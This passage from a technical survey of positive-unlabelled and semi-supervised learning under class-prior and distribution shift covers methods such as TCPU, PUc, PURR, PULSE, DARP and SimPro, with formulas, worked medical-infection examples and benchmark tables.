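Mielniczuk and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true π′ if π is known and below 1, the two classes differ, and the kernel can distinguish any two distributions. They also give an error limit that a user can calculate from the data. For a Gaussian kernel, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

|π̂′ − π′| ≤ 4 √(ln(1/δ) / N) / ‖P̂ − P̂₊‖

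where N is the size of the smallest of the three samples and δ is at most about 0.054. For 95% confidence and N = 1,000, the numerator is 0.26. The distance in the denominator can never exceed √2 for this kernel, so the limit is at least 0.18 even in the best case. That is much larger than most of the errors in the experiments, and it would rarely be useful as a margin of error.

The formula for the limit shows that TCPU is unreliable when nearly all the unlabelled examples are positive. TCPU divides by the distance between the training population and the positives, which is proportional to 1 − π. When that distance is close to zero, the division magnifies the sampling error.

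Knowing π is a strong assumption. In the experiments, Mielniczuk and colleagues estimated it with KM2, which brings back the irreducibility assumption that is not needed when π is known. The formula multiplies any error in π by (1 − π′)/(1 − π). In the tiredness example, using π = 0.75 instead of 0.7 gives π̂′ = 1 − 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.42, so a 5-point error grows to 12 points. If the shift went from 30% to 70% instead, the same error in π would shrink to about 2 points.

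An error of this size in the class prior does limited harm to a classifier. In the bell-curve example, a ratio method that used 0.75 and 0.42 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an error rate of 14.8%, compared with 13.9% for the best cut-off. The error does more harm when the goal is to estimate the class proportion, as when a health authority counts cases.

### How TCPU compares with DRPU and KM2

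Mielniczuk and colleagues compared TCPU with DRPU and with KM2-LS, which applies KM2 to the labelled positives and the test examples. KM2-LS doesn't need π or the training population. The researchers created the shifts by removing examples of one class. The table gives the average absolute error in π′ when half the training population was positive and half the positives had labels. The column headings 0.2 and 0.8 are the true values of π′.

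| Data | TCPU, 0.2 | DRPU, 0.2 | KM2-LS, 0.2 | TCPU, 0.8 | DRPU, 0.8 | KM2-LS, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.209 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Diabetes | 0.121 | 0.576 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 0.138 | 0.645 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.378 |
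| Segment (image regions) | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.493 |

When positives are common in the test data, TCPU is the most accurate on every dataset except MNIST, and KM2-LS often fails badly because it underestimates π′. When positives are rare, KM2-LS is about as good as TCPU or better. TCPU's errors are between 1.5 and 4 times as large at π′ = 0.2 as at 0.8. The formula implies this pattern if much of the error comes from KM2's estimate of π, because the multiplier (1 − π′)/(1 − π) is 1.6 at π′ = 0.2 and 0.4 at π′ = 0.8.

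On some datasets, DRPU did much worse here than in Nakajima and Sugiyama's tests. On the diabetes data, with only 10% positives in training, its average error exactly equalled the test class prior π′ at all four values tested, so it must have classified every record as negative. Its network had far fewer labelled examples from the small tabular datasets than the 2,500 positives it had for images.

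With 80% positives in training, TCPU underestimated π′, as expected from the error limit, and DRPU overestimated it. Mielniczuk and colleagues therefore propose TCPU+, which switches to KM2-LS when the distance between the training population and the positives falls below 0.02. They chose this threshold based on TCPU's performance in their own experiments, so it may not suit other data or kernels. They recommend TCPU+ because it did consistently well across the combinations of class priors they tested.

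In their 2026 conference abstract *Positive unlabeled data and prior shift estimation*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre describe their estimator as consistently on par with its competitors or better. The table supports this more strongly when the class prior rises than when it falls. The researchers leave for future work how the estimates affect classification accuracy and how to test whether the class proportions have changed.

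### Dropping the assumption that the classes stay the same

TCPU, DRPU and the shifted risk all give wrong answers if the distribution of positives or negatives changes at test time. One way to address this is to generalise the shifted risk, which is a special case of learning from two unlabelled samples with different class proportions, known as unlabelled-unlabelled (UU) learning. In PU data, the proportion of positives is 1 in the labelled sample and π in the unlabelled sample.

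Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, add two small samples from the test population, which also have known and different class proportions. For PU data, these could be a few labelled positives and some unlabelled examples from the new hospital. Subtracting one sample from the other, as in uPU, lets the method estimate an importance weight for each combination of features and class, so that training examples count according to how common their combination is at test. To cap the weights at a chosen maximum, the method divides the test density by a blend of the test and training densities. It alternates between training the classifier and the weights, using both the training and test samples.

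In their main experiments, Kumagai and colleagues used 5,000 training examples and 100 to 300 from the test population. Weighting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 points in six of seven settings, compared with training on the same data without weights. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on a diabetes survey, where the training data came from white non-Hispanic respondents and the test data from other groups. The gains are small for a method that needs the class proportions of all four samples and of the test population. These tests used pairs of mixed samples rather than PU data, and half of the test examples were always positive, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles a large change in the class prior.

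## Changes within the positive class and new classes at test time (from 2019)

The methods for class-prior shift assume that positives look the same at test as in training. This assumption fails when an infection mutates or spammers change their tactics. The table gives an invented example in which the old strain of an infection mostly caused a fever and a new strain mostly causes a cough. Half the training patients have the old strain, and 30% of the test patients have the new one.

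| Symptom | Healthy people | Old strain | New strain | All training patients | All test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 10% | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Cough | 20% | 10% | 80% | 15% | 38% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 52% |

In the training data, 89% of patients with a fever were ill (40 of 45), so a classifier learns to flag patients with a fever. Among 100 test patients, it then misses 27 ill people and wrongly flags 7 healthy ones, an error rate of 34%. Calling everyone healthy would give 30%, and flagging patients with a cough would give 20%. No threshold brings the old classifier below 24%, because it ranks fever above cough.

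The methods below differ in what they assume has stayed the same.

### When the posterior stays the same

Sakai and Shimizu (2019), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume covariate shift, in which the posterior stays the same and only the mix of features changes. Their method, PUc, uses labelled positives, unlabelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, and gives each training example the importance weight

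w(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

The same weight is correct for the labelled positives. By the definition of the posterior, π p₊(x) equals the posterior times p(x). Multiplying by w(x) turns this into the posterior times p′(x), which is the density of positives in the test population. The uPU formula therefore becomes

R = π E₊[w ℓ(g)] + Eᵤ[w ℓ(−g)] − π E₊[w ℓ(−g)]

Suppose 25% of training patients and 50% of test patients are over 60, and 40% of older people and 10% of younger people are ill in both populations. Older patients get a weight of 2 and younger ones a weight of 2/3. Older ill people make up 10% of the training population and younger ill people 7.5%. The weights change these figures to 20% and 5%, which are correct for the test population. The formula requires π but not π′.

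As with class-prior shift, weighting helps mainly when the model is too simple to fit the posterior everywhere. Sakai and Shimizu also show that weighting is unnecessary if only the negatives change. The labelled positives then still represent the positives at test, so one can use uPU with the test prior and the unlabelled test examples, whose average is written E′ᵤ:

R = π′ E₊[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + E′ᵤ[ℓ(−g)]

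This formula also handles a pure class-prior shift. If the positives change, it is wrong.

They tested this on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives, 100 labelled positives and 500 unlabelled images from each population. They changed a class by altering how common its digits were. For example, zeros and twos made up 10% of the positives in training and 90% at test. The table gives the error rates, averaged over 100 trials.

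| What changed | PUc | uPU on training data | uPU with unlabelled test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 31.7% | 33.7% | 47.1% |
| Negatives only | 30.7% | 32.9% | 19.9% |

Weighting improved results by about two points in both cases, far less than choosing the right formula instead of the wrong one did. On seven benchmark datasets, PUc's error rate was up to 4.4 points lower than unweighted uPU's, but it was no lower on one dataset.

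*Positive-Unlabeled AUC Maximization Under Covariate Shift* (2025) adapts the idea to ranking. It combines two estimates of the test AUC, neither of which needs a class prior. One compares weighted positives with weighted unlabelled training examples, and the other compares weighted positives with unlabelled test examples.

### When only the negatives stay the same

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) holds only the distribution of the negatives fixed, because spam, for example, changes quickly while legitimate email changes slowly. The positives at test time may have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

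The old positives are still useful because they help to estimate the distribution of the negatives. In the infection example, 45% of training patients have a fever. Old-strain patients account for 0.5 × 80% = 40 percentage points of this, which leaves 5 points for the healthy half, so 10% of healthy people have a fever. The same subtraction gives 20% for cough and 70% for neither. At test, healthy people make up 70% of the population, so 0.7 × 20% = 14% of test patients are healthy people with a cough. Since 38% of test patients have a cough, the remaining 24% must be ill people with a cough. Patients with a cough are therefore 63% likely to be ill, and the classifier should flag them, although no labelled example of the new strain exists.

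Hammoudeh and Lowd's two-step method does this with classifiers:

1. Train a PU classifier on the labelled positives and the unlabelled training examples. Weight each unlabelled example by its probability of being negative, so that the weighted set represents the negatives.
2. Train the final classifier on this set and the unlabelled test examples. This is PU learning with the classes swapped, since the negatives are now the known class.

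The risk in step 2 is

R = (1 − π′) E₋[ℓ(−g)] + | E′ᵤ[ℓ(g)] − (1 − π′) E₋[ℓ(g)] |

The term between the bars is the loss on the new positives. The absolute value guards against negative estimates, as nnPU's correction does, but unlike that correction it works with ordinary training software. A variant of step 2 also uses the old labelled positives, which helps if some of them resemble the new ones.

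Errors in step 1 carry over into step 2. The recursive estimator, PURR, avoids separate steps by replacing each average over the negatives with the PU subtraction:

E₋[·] = | Eᵤ[·] − π E₊[·] | / (1 − π)

The rule that flags coughs leaves 85% of training patients and 90% of old-strain patients unflagged, so it leaves (85% − 0.5 × 90%) / 0.5 = 80% of healthy people unflagged. At test, 62% of patients are unflagged. Healthy unflagged people make up 0.7 × 80% = 56% of patients, so the remaining 6% are missed cases. Adding the false alarms, which are 0.7 × 20% = 14% of patients, gives the correct error rate of 20%.

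Both approaches need unlabelled data from the training and test populations, because the training pool supplies the negatives and only the test pool has information about the new positives. They also need the class prior of each population, which Hammoudeh and Lowd treat as known. Learning is impossible if every training example is positive, because there are no negatives to recover.

The table gives their error rates in percent, averaged over 100 trials. In each row, the two class priors were both 0.4 or both 0.5. For nnPU, the table gives the better of two results, one from the unlabelled test data alone and one from both unlabelled sets together.

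| Task at test | Labelled positives | Two-step | Two-step with old positives | PURR | PUc | nnPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd against even digits | All odd digits | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Odd against even digits | 7 and 9 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 26.8 | 35.1 |
| 5 and 7 against 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 17.1 | 30.9 |
| Vehicles against animals | All vehicles | 15.5 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
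| Vehicles against animals | Aeroplanes | 15.1 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 27.4 |
| Aeroplanes and cars against deer and horses | Cats and dogs | 11.2 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 33.1 | 47.5 |

When the positives do not change, nnPU performs best, so the extra subtractions make results worse in that case. When the positives do change, the new methods have much lower error rates. The old positives help if they include some of the test classes and hurt if they include none. PURR usually does worse than the two-step methods on the digits, which Hammoudeh and Lowd explain by saying that its three subtractions make it harder to train.

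A low π also helps, because the negatives are then easier to find. On odd and even digits, with sevens and nines as the labelled positives, the two-step method with old positives had an error rate of 5.3% at π = 0.29 and 11.1% at π = 0.71.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared their methods with PUSB, which relies on the labels preserving the order of the posterior. They reproduced the biased labelling from the PUSB paper, in which the clearest positives get labels, and selected the positives in the unlabelled training set the same way. With 6,000 examples in each unlabelled set, PUSB had error rates of 14.2% on MNIST, 10.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 32.1% on Kuzushiji-MNIST. nnPU, which ignores the bias, had 8.0%, 8.2% and 24.1%. The two-step method with old positives was better than nnPU only on Fashion-MNIST, at 4.8%. They conclude that this kind of labelling changes the data only slightly. PUSB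 used one unlabelled set and their methods used two, but halving the size of their sets changed the comparison with PUSB in only one case.

### Ranking without the test class prior

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues prove in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (2024) that the test prior is not needed to rank examples if the distribution of negatives stays the same.

Let A(P, Q) be the probability that a random example from P scores higher than one from Q, with ties counting one half. The goal is to maximise A(test positives, negatives). The test population is a mixture, and a random negative beats another random negative half the time, so

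A(test population, negatives) = π′ × AUC + (1 − π′)/2

For any fixed π′ above zero, the classifier with the highest left-hand side also has the highest AUC, so the value of π′ doesn't affect which classifier is best. In the infection example, a score that depends only on cough gives a left-hand side of 0.59, so its AUC is (0.59 − 0.35) / 0.3 = 0.8.

The negatives are not available either, but the training population is a mixture of them and the old positives. Subtracting the old positives leaves the quantity to maximise:

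A(test population, training population) − π A(test population, labelled positives)

It contains π but not π′.

In the experiments, training used 10 labelled positives, 5,000 unlabelled training examples and 5,000 unlabelled test examples, with π = 0.1. Some types of positive appeared only at test time. The table shows mean AUCs over eight runs for the new method, AUC training that ignores the shift, and PURR, which received the true π′.

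| Data | π′ | New method | AUC training without correction | PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.815 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.800 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.787 | 0.937 | 0.920 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.961 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.518 | 0.511 |
| SVHN | 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.874 | 0.750 | 0.710 |

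Kumagai and colleagues count their method as the best, or not significantly different from the best, in 11 of 12 settings, but with only eight runs the significance test can miss large differences. The method needs enough new positives in the unlabelled test data to learn from. When positives were rare at test, its average AUC was lower than that of uncorrected AUC training on three of the four datasets, but at π′ = 0.3 it beat uncorrected training on all four. It also improved with more unlabelled test data. On CIFAR-10, its AUC averaged over the test priors rose from 0.683 with 100 examples to 0.809 with 5,000.

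The method tolerated errors in π. When the true π was 0.1, KM2's estimates ranged from 0.077 to 0.146, and using them changed the AUC by at most about 0.02. Setting π too high improved the AUC on most datasets, but this gain disappeared when the old types of positive no longer occurred in the test data.

### Using a few examples from the test population

In *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025) collect a small PU dataset from the test population in addition to the PU training data, so they don't have to decide what has stayed the same between the two. They estimate an importance weight for each combination of features and class, as does the unlabelled-unlabelled (UU) method of 2026, and report that their method outperformed existing ones on seven real datasets.

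The UU method extends this one to any two samples, a and b, with known shares of positives θₐ and θ_b. The distribution of the positives follows from

p₊(x) = [(1 − θ_b) pₐ(x) − (1 − θₐ) p_b(x)] / (θₐ − θ_b)

In the PU case, θₐ is 1 and the formula reduces to p₊ = pₐ. With shares of 80% and 20%, the formula becomes p₊ = 1.33 pₐ − 0.33 p_b. With shares of 60% and 40%, it becomes p₊ = 3 pₐ − 2 p_b, and the sampling error of an average over the positives is about 2.6 times as large as with 80% and 20%, for samples of the same size. The larger error matters because the samples from the test population are small.

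A natural baseline is to ignore the training data and learn only from these small samples. Kumagai and colleagues compared it with weighting on images under two kinds of shift. In one, some types of image were missing from training, and weighting reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.3% for the baseline. In the other, the relation between features and class changed, and the baseline was better on MNIST (73.3% against 72.1%) and Fashion-MNIST (89.3% against 88.4%), though not on CIFAR-10. Training data are therefore most useful when that relation has not changed and the task is hard to learn from a few hundred examples.

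### A class that is missing from training

In open-set label shift, the training data have labels for all the known classes, but the unlabelled test data may also contain one new class. The proportions of the known classes may change, while the distribution of features within each of them stays the same. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives the example of a system that recognises known diseases when COVID-19 arrives.

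If there is only one known class, this is PU learning, with the known class as the positives and the new class as the negatives. As in PU learning, the data alone do not determine the shares, because some apparent flu and cold cases could belong to a new disease with partly identical symptoms. Garg and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable if each known class has a region of features where no other class occurs, including the new one. This extends the anchor set condition to several classes.

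One could then treat each known class in turn as the positives, estimate its share at test and assign whatever remains to the new class. But if each of ten estimates is two points too high, the estimate for the new class is 20 points too low. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, reduces the problem to a single PU task:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes, and use best-bin estimation to estimate each one's share at test.
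2. Rescale these shares to add up to 1. Resample the training data so that the known classes occur in these proportions.
3. Treat the resampled data as labelled positives and the test data as unlabelled. Estimate the share of the new class and train a classifier to detect it, as TEDⁿ does.
4. For test examples that probably belong to a known class, use the ordinary classifier, corrected for the new proportions.

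Rescaling removes errors that multiply every class's estimate by the same factor. If the estimates for flu and colds are 33% and 22% instead of 30% and 20%, the rescaled shares are still 60% and 40%.

On CIFAR-10, PULSE had an accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 83.6% for solving separate PU problems and 67.1% for a classifier that doesn't account for the new class. On CIFAR-100, which has many more classes, the accuracies were 63.4%, 36.3% and 46.6%, respectively. There, solving separate PU problems identified 99.1% of examples from the new class but correctly classified only 22.6% of those from known classes. Its average error in estimating the new class's share was 0.298, compared with 0.078 for PULSE.

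Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, replace the condition about regions with a formula that relates the classes. The density of each class k, including the new one, is

f_k(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here f₀ is the density of one known class and can have any shape, and φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance. The method fits the numbers α_k and β_k by EM. The classes may overlap everywhere. The earlier bell-curve example satisfies the formula because its density ratio is e^(2x). The method also gives confidence intervals for the class shares, which PULSE does not.

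In simulations that satisfied the formula, with 40% of test cases in the new class, the typical error in estimating that share was 4 points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true shares in 93% to 95% of runs. Liu and colleagues then used data on mobile phones, with the most expensive price range as the new class. Their method classified 94.5% of phones correctly and PULSE 78.9%. PULSE estimated the new class's share well, at 38.8% instead of 40%, but it estimated the shares of the known classes as 11%, 13% and 37% instead of 20% each.

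### When the part held fixed changes

In the infection example, the posterior for a cough rises from 33% in training to 63% at test, so PUc's assumption is false. PUc gives patients with a cough more weight but still treats only a third of them as ill. It therefore keeps flagging fevers, with an error rate of 34%. Its weights imply that 28% of test patients are ill, close enough to the true 30% that a check against a health survey would not reveal the fault. PUc also has no relevant training examples to weight if the new positives look like nothing in the training data, as when aeroplanes and cars replaced cats and dogs.

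Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods go wrong when the negatives change. Suppose an unrelated illness gives 40% of uninfected people a fever, while 20% still have a cough. Fever then occurs in 31% of test patients. The methods subtract only 7 percentage points for uninfected people, so they treat 77% of patients with a fever as infected, when the true figure is 10%. The classifier flags both fevers and coughs, and its error rate is 45% instead of the achievable 20%. The AUC method makes the same subtraction and ranks fever above cough, which gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, instead of 0.8.

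Smaller changes may do less harm. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on emails from 2005 and tested on emails from 2007. The legitimate emails came largely from Enron in 2005 and mostly from a university server in 2007, so the negatives had changed too. When half of each set was spam, their methods had error rates of 25% to 29%, compared with 34.6% for PUc and 40.5% for nnPU. However, a classifier trained on labelled 2007 emails had an error rate of 0.6%.

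Methods that use examples from the test population can give wrong results if the user enters the wrong class proportions. For example, if two samples have 70% and 30% positives but the user enters 80% and 20%, the subtraction produces a "positive" distribution that is one-sixth negative. In the PU version, the labelled positives from the test population must also satisfy SCAR, or the weights will reproduce their bias.

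PULSE treats a change in a known class as a new class. If flu starts to cause different symptoms, PULSE counts the flu patients who no longer resemble the training cases as having the new disease. If some patients with the new disease have the same symptoms as flu patients, PULSE underestimates the new disease's share. Liu and colleagues' method allows for this overlap but relies on an assumed formula for the densities, and they leave the effects of a wrong formula to future work.

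## Semi-supervised learning with unequal class proportions in labelled and unlabelled data (from 2020)

Many datasets have some labels for every class, which removes the main difficulty of PU learning. The class proportions may still differ between the labelled and unlabelled data. For example, a hospital might label 100 scans of each of two diseases, although one is nine times as common as the other in its archive.

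### How a mismatch feeds on itself

Pseudo-labelling trains a classifier on its own confident predictions. Most methods in this section build on FixMatch (2020). For each unlabelled image, FixMatch predicts the class of a lightly altered copy. If the predicted class has a probability of at least 95%, it becomes a pseudo-label, and the classifier learns to predict it for a heavily altered copy of the same image.

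Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of classes A and B misclassifies 20% of each, and the unlabelled pool contains 900 examples of A and 100 of B. The classifier labels 80 of the B examples correctly, but it also labels 180 of the A examples as B, so 69% of the 260 "B" pseudo-labels are wrong. Only 3% of the 740 "A" pseudo-labels are wrong.

Training on these pseudo-labels makes the errors harder to undo. The classifier initially gives each of the 260 examples an 80% chance of being B, which would be correct if the classes were equally common. Training on the pseudo-labels as if they were true pushes that probability towards 100%, although only 31% of the examples are B. A confidence threshold only partly prevents this, because the confidence is calculated from the wrong class proportions. An example whose features are 19 times as common in B as in A just reaches 95% confidence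 when the classes are assumed to be equally common, but its true probability of being B in this pool is 68%.

The bias takes another form when the labelled data are long-tailed, with many examples of a few classes and few of the rest. The classifier then rarely predicts the small classes. In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (2020), Kim, Hur and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest class had 150 times as many examples as the smallest in both the labelled and unlabelled data, but this ratio grew to 1,046 in the pseudo-labels.

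Unlabelled data can therefore reduce accuracy. In another test, the labelled data had an imbalance ratio of 100 and the unlabelled pool had equal classes. A network trained on the labelled images alone reached 58.8% accuracy on a balanced test set. Adding the pool with MixMatch, a standard pseudo-labelling method, lowered this to 41.5%.

### Aligning pseudo-labels with a class distribution

The simplest correction multiplies each predicted probability by the class's target share divided by its average predicted share, then rescales each example's probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the average predicted share of B is 35.6% and the target is 10%. The 80% predictions fall to 45% and the 20% predictions to 5%. The new average is 15% rather than 10% because each example is rescaled separately.

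DARP, the method of Kim and colleagues, matches the target exactly while changing the pseudo-labels as little as possible:

1. Estimate the number of pool examples in each class.
2. For each class, keep only the highest probabilities, up to twice that number of examples, and set the rest to zero.
3. Scale each class's probabilities so that their total equals the estimated number.
4. Scale each example's probabilities so that they add up to 1.
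5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, about ten times in all.

Confident pseudo-labels change less than doubtful ones. Without step 2, DARP turns the 80% and 20% in the example into 30.8% and 2.7%, which are the correct posteriors for the pool.

When the unlabelled pool's class proportions may differ from those of the labelled data, step 1 uses the same confusion-matrix equation as BBSE. Kim and colleagues hold back only ten labelled examples per class for it. With a hit rate of 80%, seeing one false alarm in ten instead of two raises the estimated share of B from 10% to 23%.

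Even so, estimating the proportions helped. On the pool with equal classes, ReMixMatch, which uses the simple correction above, had an accuracy of 48.3% with the labelled proportions as its target and 85.0% with estimated proportions. Adding DARP to the latter raised accuracy to 89.7%.

*CReST* uses the fact that, in long-tailed data, the few pseudo-labels given to small classes are usually correct and so safe to use. Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) found that FixMatch recognised only 8.4% of test images from the smallest CIFAR-10 class, but 97.7% of the images it assigned to that class belonged there. CReST trains a network, adds pseudo-labelled examples to the labelled set, and trains again. It adds all the examples predicted to be in the smallest class but only a fraction of those predicted to be in larger ones. With an imbalance ratio of 100 and a typical form of its sampling rule, it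 adds 10% of the examples predicted to be in the largest class.

A variant, CReST+, also aligns the pseudo-labels to a target that becomes more balanced with each round of training. For example, raising the class shares to the power 0.5 turns a target of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. Wei and colleagues start with the labelled proportions because a balanced target would add wrong pseudo-labels to the small classes before the network is accurate enough. They assume that the unlabelled data has roughly the same class proportions as the labelled data.

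### Adapting to an unknown pool

Wei and Gan (2023), in *Towards Realistic Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, compare the pool with three reference distributions, or anchors: the labelled proportions, equal proportions, and the labelled proportions in reverse order. Their method, ACR, keeps a running estimate of the pool's proportions from its own predictions and measures the distance d to each anchor. It then corrects the network's score for each class:

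corrected score = score − τ × log(labelled share of the class)

τ = 2 exp(d_labelled) / [exp(d_labelled) + exp(d_equal) + exp(d_reversed)]

This logit adjustment is the posterior correction in logarithmic form. If the pool matches the labelled data, no correction is needed and τ should be 0. If the classes are equally common in the pool, τ should be 1. If the pool is reversed, τ should be 2, because each class's reversed share is proportional to one divided by its labelled share. For ten classes with a ratio of 100, the formula gives about 0.08, 0.81 and 1.76 for these three cases when the estimated proportions are exact.

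ACR trains one output layer with these pseudo-labels and another with a fixed, stronger correction. The two layers share the same features, and the second makes the final predictions. When Wei and Gan also fixed τ at 2 for the first layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 76.8% with an unlabelled pool that matched the labelled data, but barely changed with the other two pools. The adaptive formula therefore mainly prevented overcorrection.

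No value of τ describes a pool in which the medium-sized classes are the most common. Du, Han and Huang (2024), in *SimPro*, drop the anchors and estimate the proportions with a form of EM that trains the network at the same time:

1. Multiply the network's class scores, on an exponential scale, by the current estimate of the pool's proportions, and rescale them to get a posterior for each unlabelled image.
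2. Keep the images whose highest posterior passes a threshold.
3. Average their posteriors to update the estimate, using a running average.
4. Train the network on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with a correction for the class proportions of the combined data, so that its scores reflect only the features.

Because of step 2, a class whose images rarely pass the threshold gets too small a share in step 3. For two classes, Du and colleagues prove that the extra error rate is at most the error in the estimated share for the combined data, divided by twice the product of the two true shares. A five-point error in the estimated share therefore adds at most 10 points to the error rate when the classes are equal, and at most 28 points when their shares are 10% and 90%.

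### Results on one benchmark

Wei and Gan's paper and *SimPro* use the same version of CIFAR-10, which has about 1,240 labelled images, with 500 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The largest class in the unlabelled pool has 4,000 images. The "middle" pool has mostly medium-sized classes, and the "head-tail" pool has mostly the largest and smallest ones. The test set is balanced, and a network trained only on the labelled images has an accuracy of 47.3%. DASO (2022) combines the classifier's pseudo-labels with pseudo-labels based on feature similarity.

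| Method | Matched pool | Equal classes | Reversed pool | Middle | Head-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.8% | 73.0% | 62.5% | 71.7% | 66.6% |
| DARP | 74.5% | 82.5% | 70.1% | – | – |
| CReST+ | 76.3% | 82.2% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| DASO | 76.0% | 86.6% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| ACR | 81.6% | 92.1% | 85.0% | – | – |
| ACR without anchors | 76.1% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
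| SimPro | 80.7% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 83.0% |

CReST+ gained 8.5 points over FixMatch on the matched pool, where its assumption holds, and almost nothing on the reversed pool. The anchors helped ACR only on the matched pool, where they also put it slightly ahead of SimPro. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the pool with equal classes has 40,000 images and the matched pool has about 9,900.

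SimPro also needs many unlabelled images in each training step. In a test with a ratio of 150 and a matched pool, its accuracy was 75.2% with eight unlabelled images per labelled one. With the usual two, its accuracy was 52.7%, which is worse than FixMatch.

### When there are only a few labels

*Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class. The table gives the accuracies for a pool of 12,390 images. In the unequal pools, the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. CGMatch (2025) is a pseudo-labelling method that does not correct for unequal classes.

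| Method | Equal classes | Long-tailed pool | Irregular pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 61.3% | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| CGMatch | 65.6% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| ACR | 55.4% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| SimPro | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| CPG | 62.4% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Hou and colleagues | 77.8% | 62.4% | 66.0% |

SimPro is only slightly better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. It estimates the class proportions of the unlabelled pool from the predictions of a network that has seen 40 labelled images, and that estimate then affects the next predictions. ACR's correction changes nothing because the labelled classes are the same size, which makes its three anchors identical.

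CPG, from *Keep It on a Leash* (2025), adds reliable pseudo-labels to the labelled set so that the enlarged set has known class proportions, then applies logit adjustment for those proportions. This avoids having to estimate the class proportions of the unlabelled pool. With four labels per class, CPG beat SimPro by a wide margin but was no better than CGMatch on two of the three pools.

Hou and colleagues' own method also makes no estimate of the pool. It trains the main output layer only on true labels and a separate one on both true labels and pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels count less when the network's confidence is below average or its two best guesses are close. It also compares images with each other, directly and through chains of similar images, and trains the network to give related images similar features.

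In tests of the components, the separate output layer raised average accuracy by 4.0 points, the weighting by a further 5.4, and the comparison between images by 2.9. Most of the gain therefore came from using doubtful pseudo-labels more carefully. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, discarding unlabelled examples with low confidence or inconsistent predictions.

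Estimating the class proportions of the unlabelled pool is less risky with more labels. Hou and colleagues used 10% of the images as labelled data on ImageNet-127, a large set of photographs whose largest class has 286 times as many images as its smallest. SimPro reached 46.9% accuracy, ACR 47.6%, CPG 50.4% and their own method 53.8%.

### Labelling rates that differ between classes

Labels are "missing not at random" when the chance that an example is labelled depends on information the label would provide, such as the example's class. If that chance depends only on the class, the labelled examples of each class are a random sample of that class, so the labelled data and the pool differ only by a class-prior shift.

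Suppose we add 100 labelled examples of each class to the earlier pool of 900 As and 100 Bs. The labelling rate is then 100 / 1,000 = 10% for A and 100 / 200 = 50% for B. Weighting each labelled example by the inverse of its class's rate, 10 for A and 2 for B, makes the labelled data count as 1,000 As and 200 Bs. These rates are used in the same way as the propensity scores for positives, but they vary by class.

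Finding the rates requires estimating the size of each class in the pool. Counting the raw pseudo-labels, 740 A and 260 B, gives weights of 8.4 and 3.6. Applying BBSE or EM to the pool first gives the correct weights.

*On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) combines inverse weights with pseudo-labels in a doubly robust estimator. The usual form of such an estimator starts with the loss that the pseudo-label implies for every example, then uses the labelled examples to correct it:

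loss = loss from pseudo-label + (1 / labelling rate) × (loss from true label − loss from pseudo-label)

*Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) estimates the class distribution of the unlabelled data with a doubly robust estimator.

For example, the classifier's probabilities of 80% and 20% add up to 456 Bs among all 1,200 examples. They also imply 32 Bs among the 100 labelled As, which is 32 too many, and 68 among the 100 labelled Bs, which is 32 too few. The correction weights these errors by 10 and 2 respectively, giving 456 − 320 + 64 = 200, which is the true count despite the poor probabilities.

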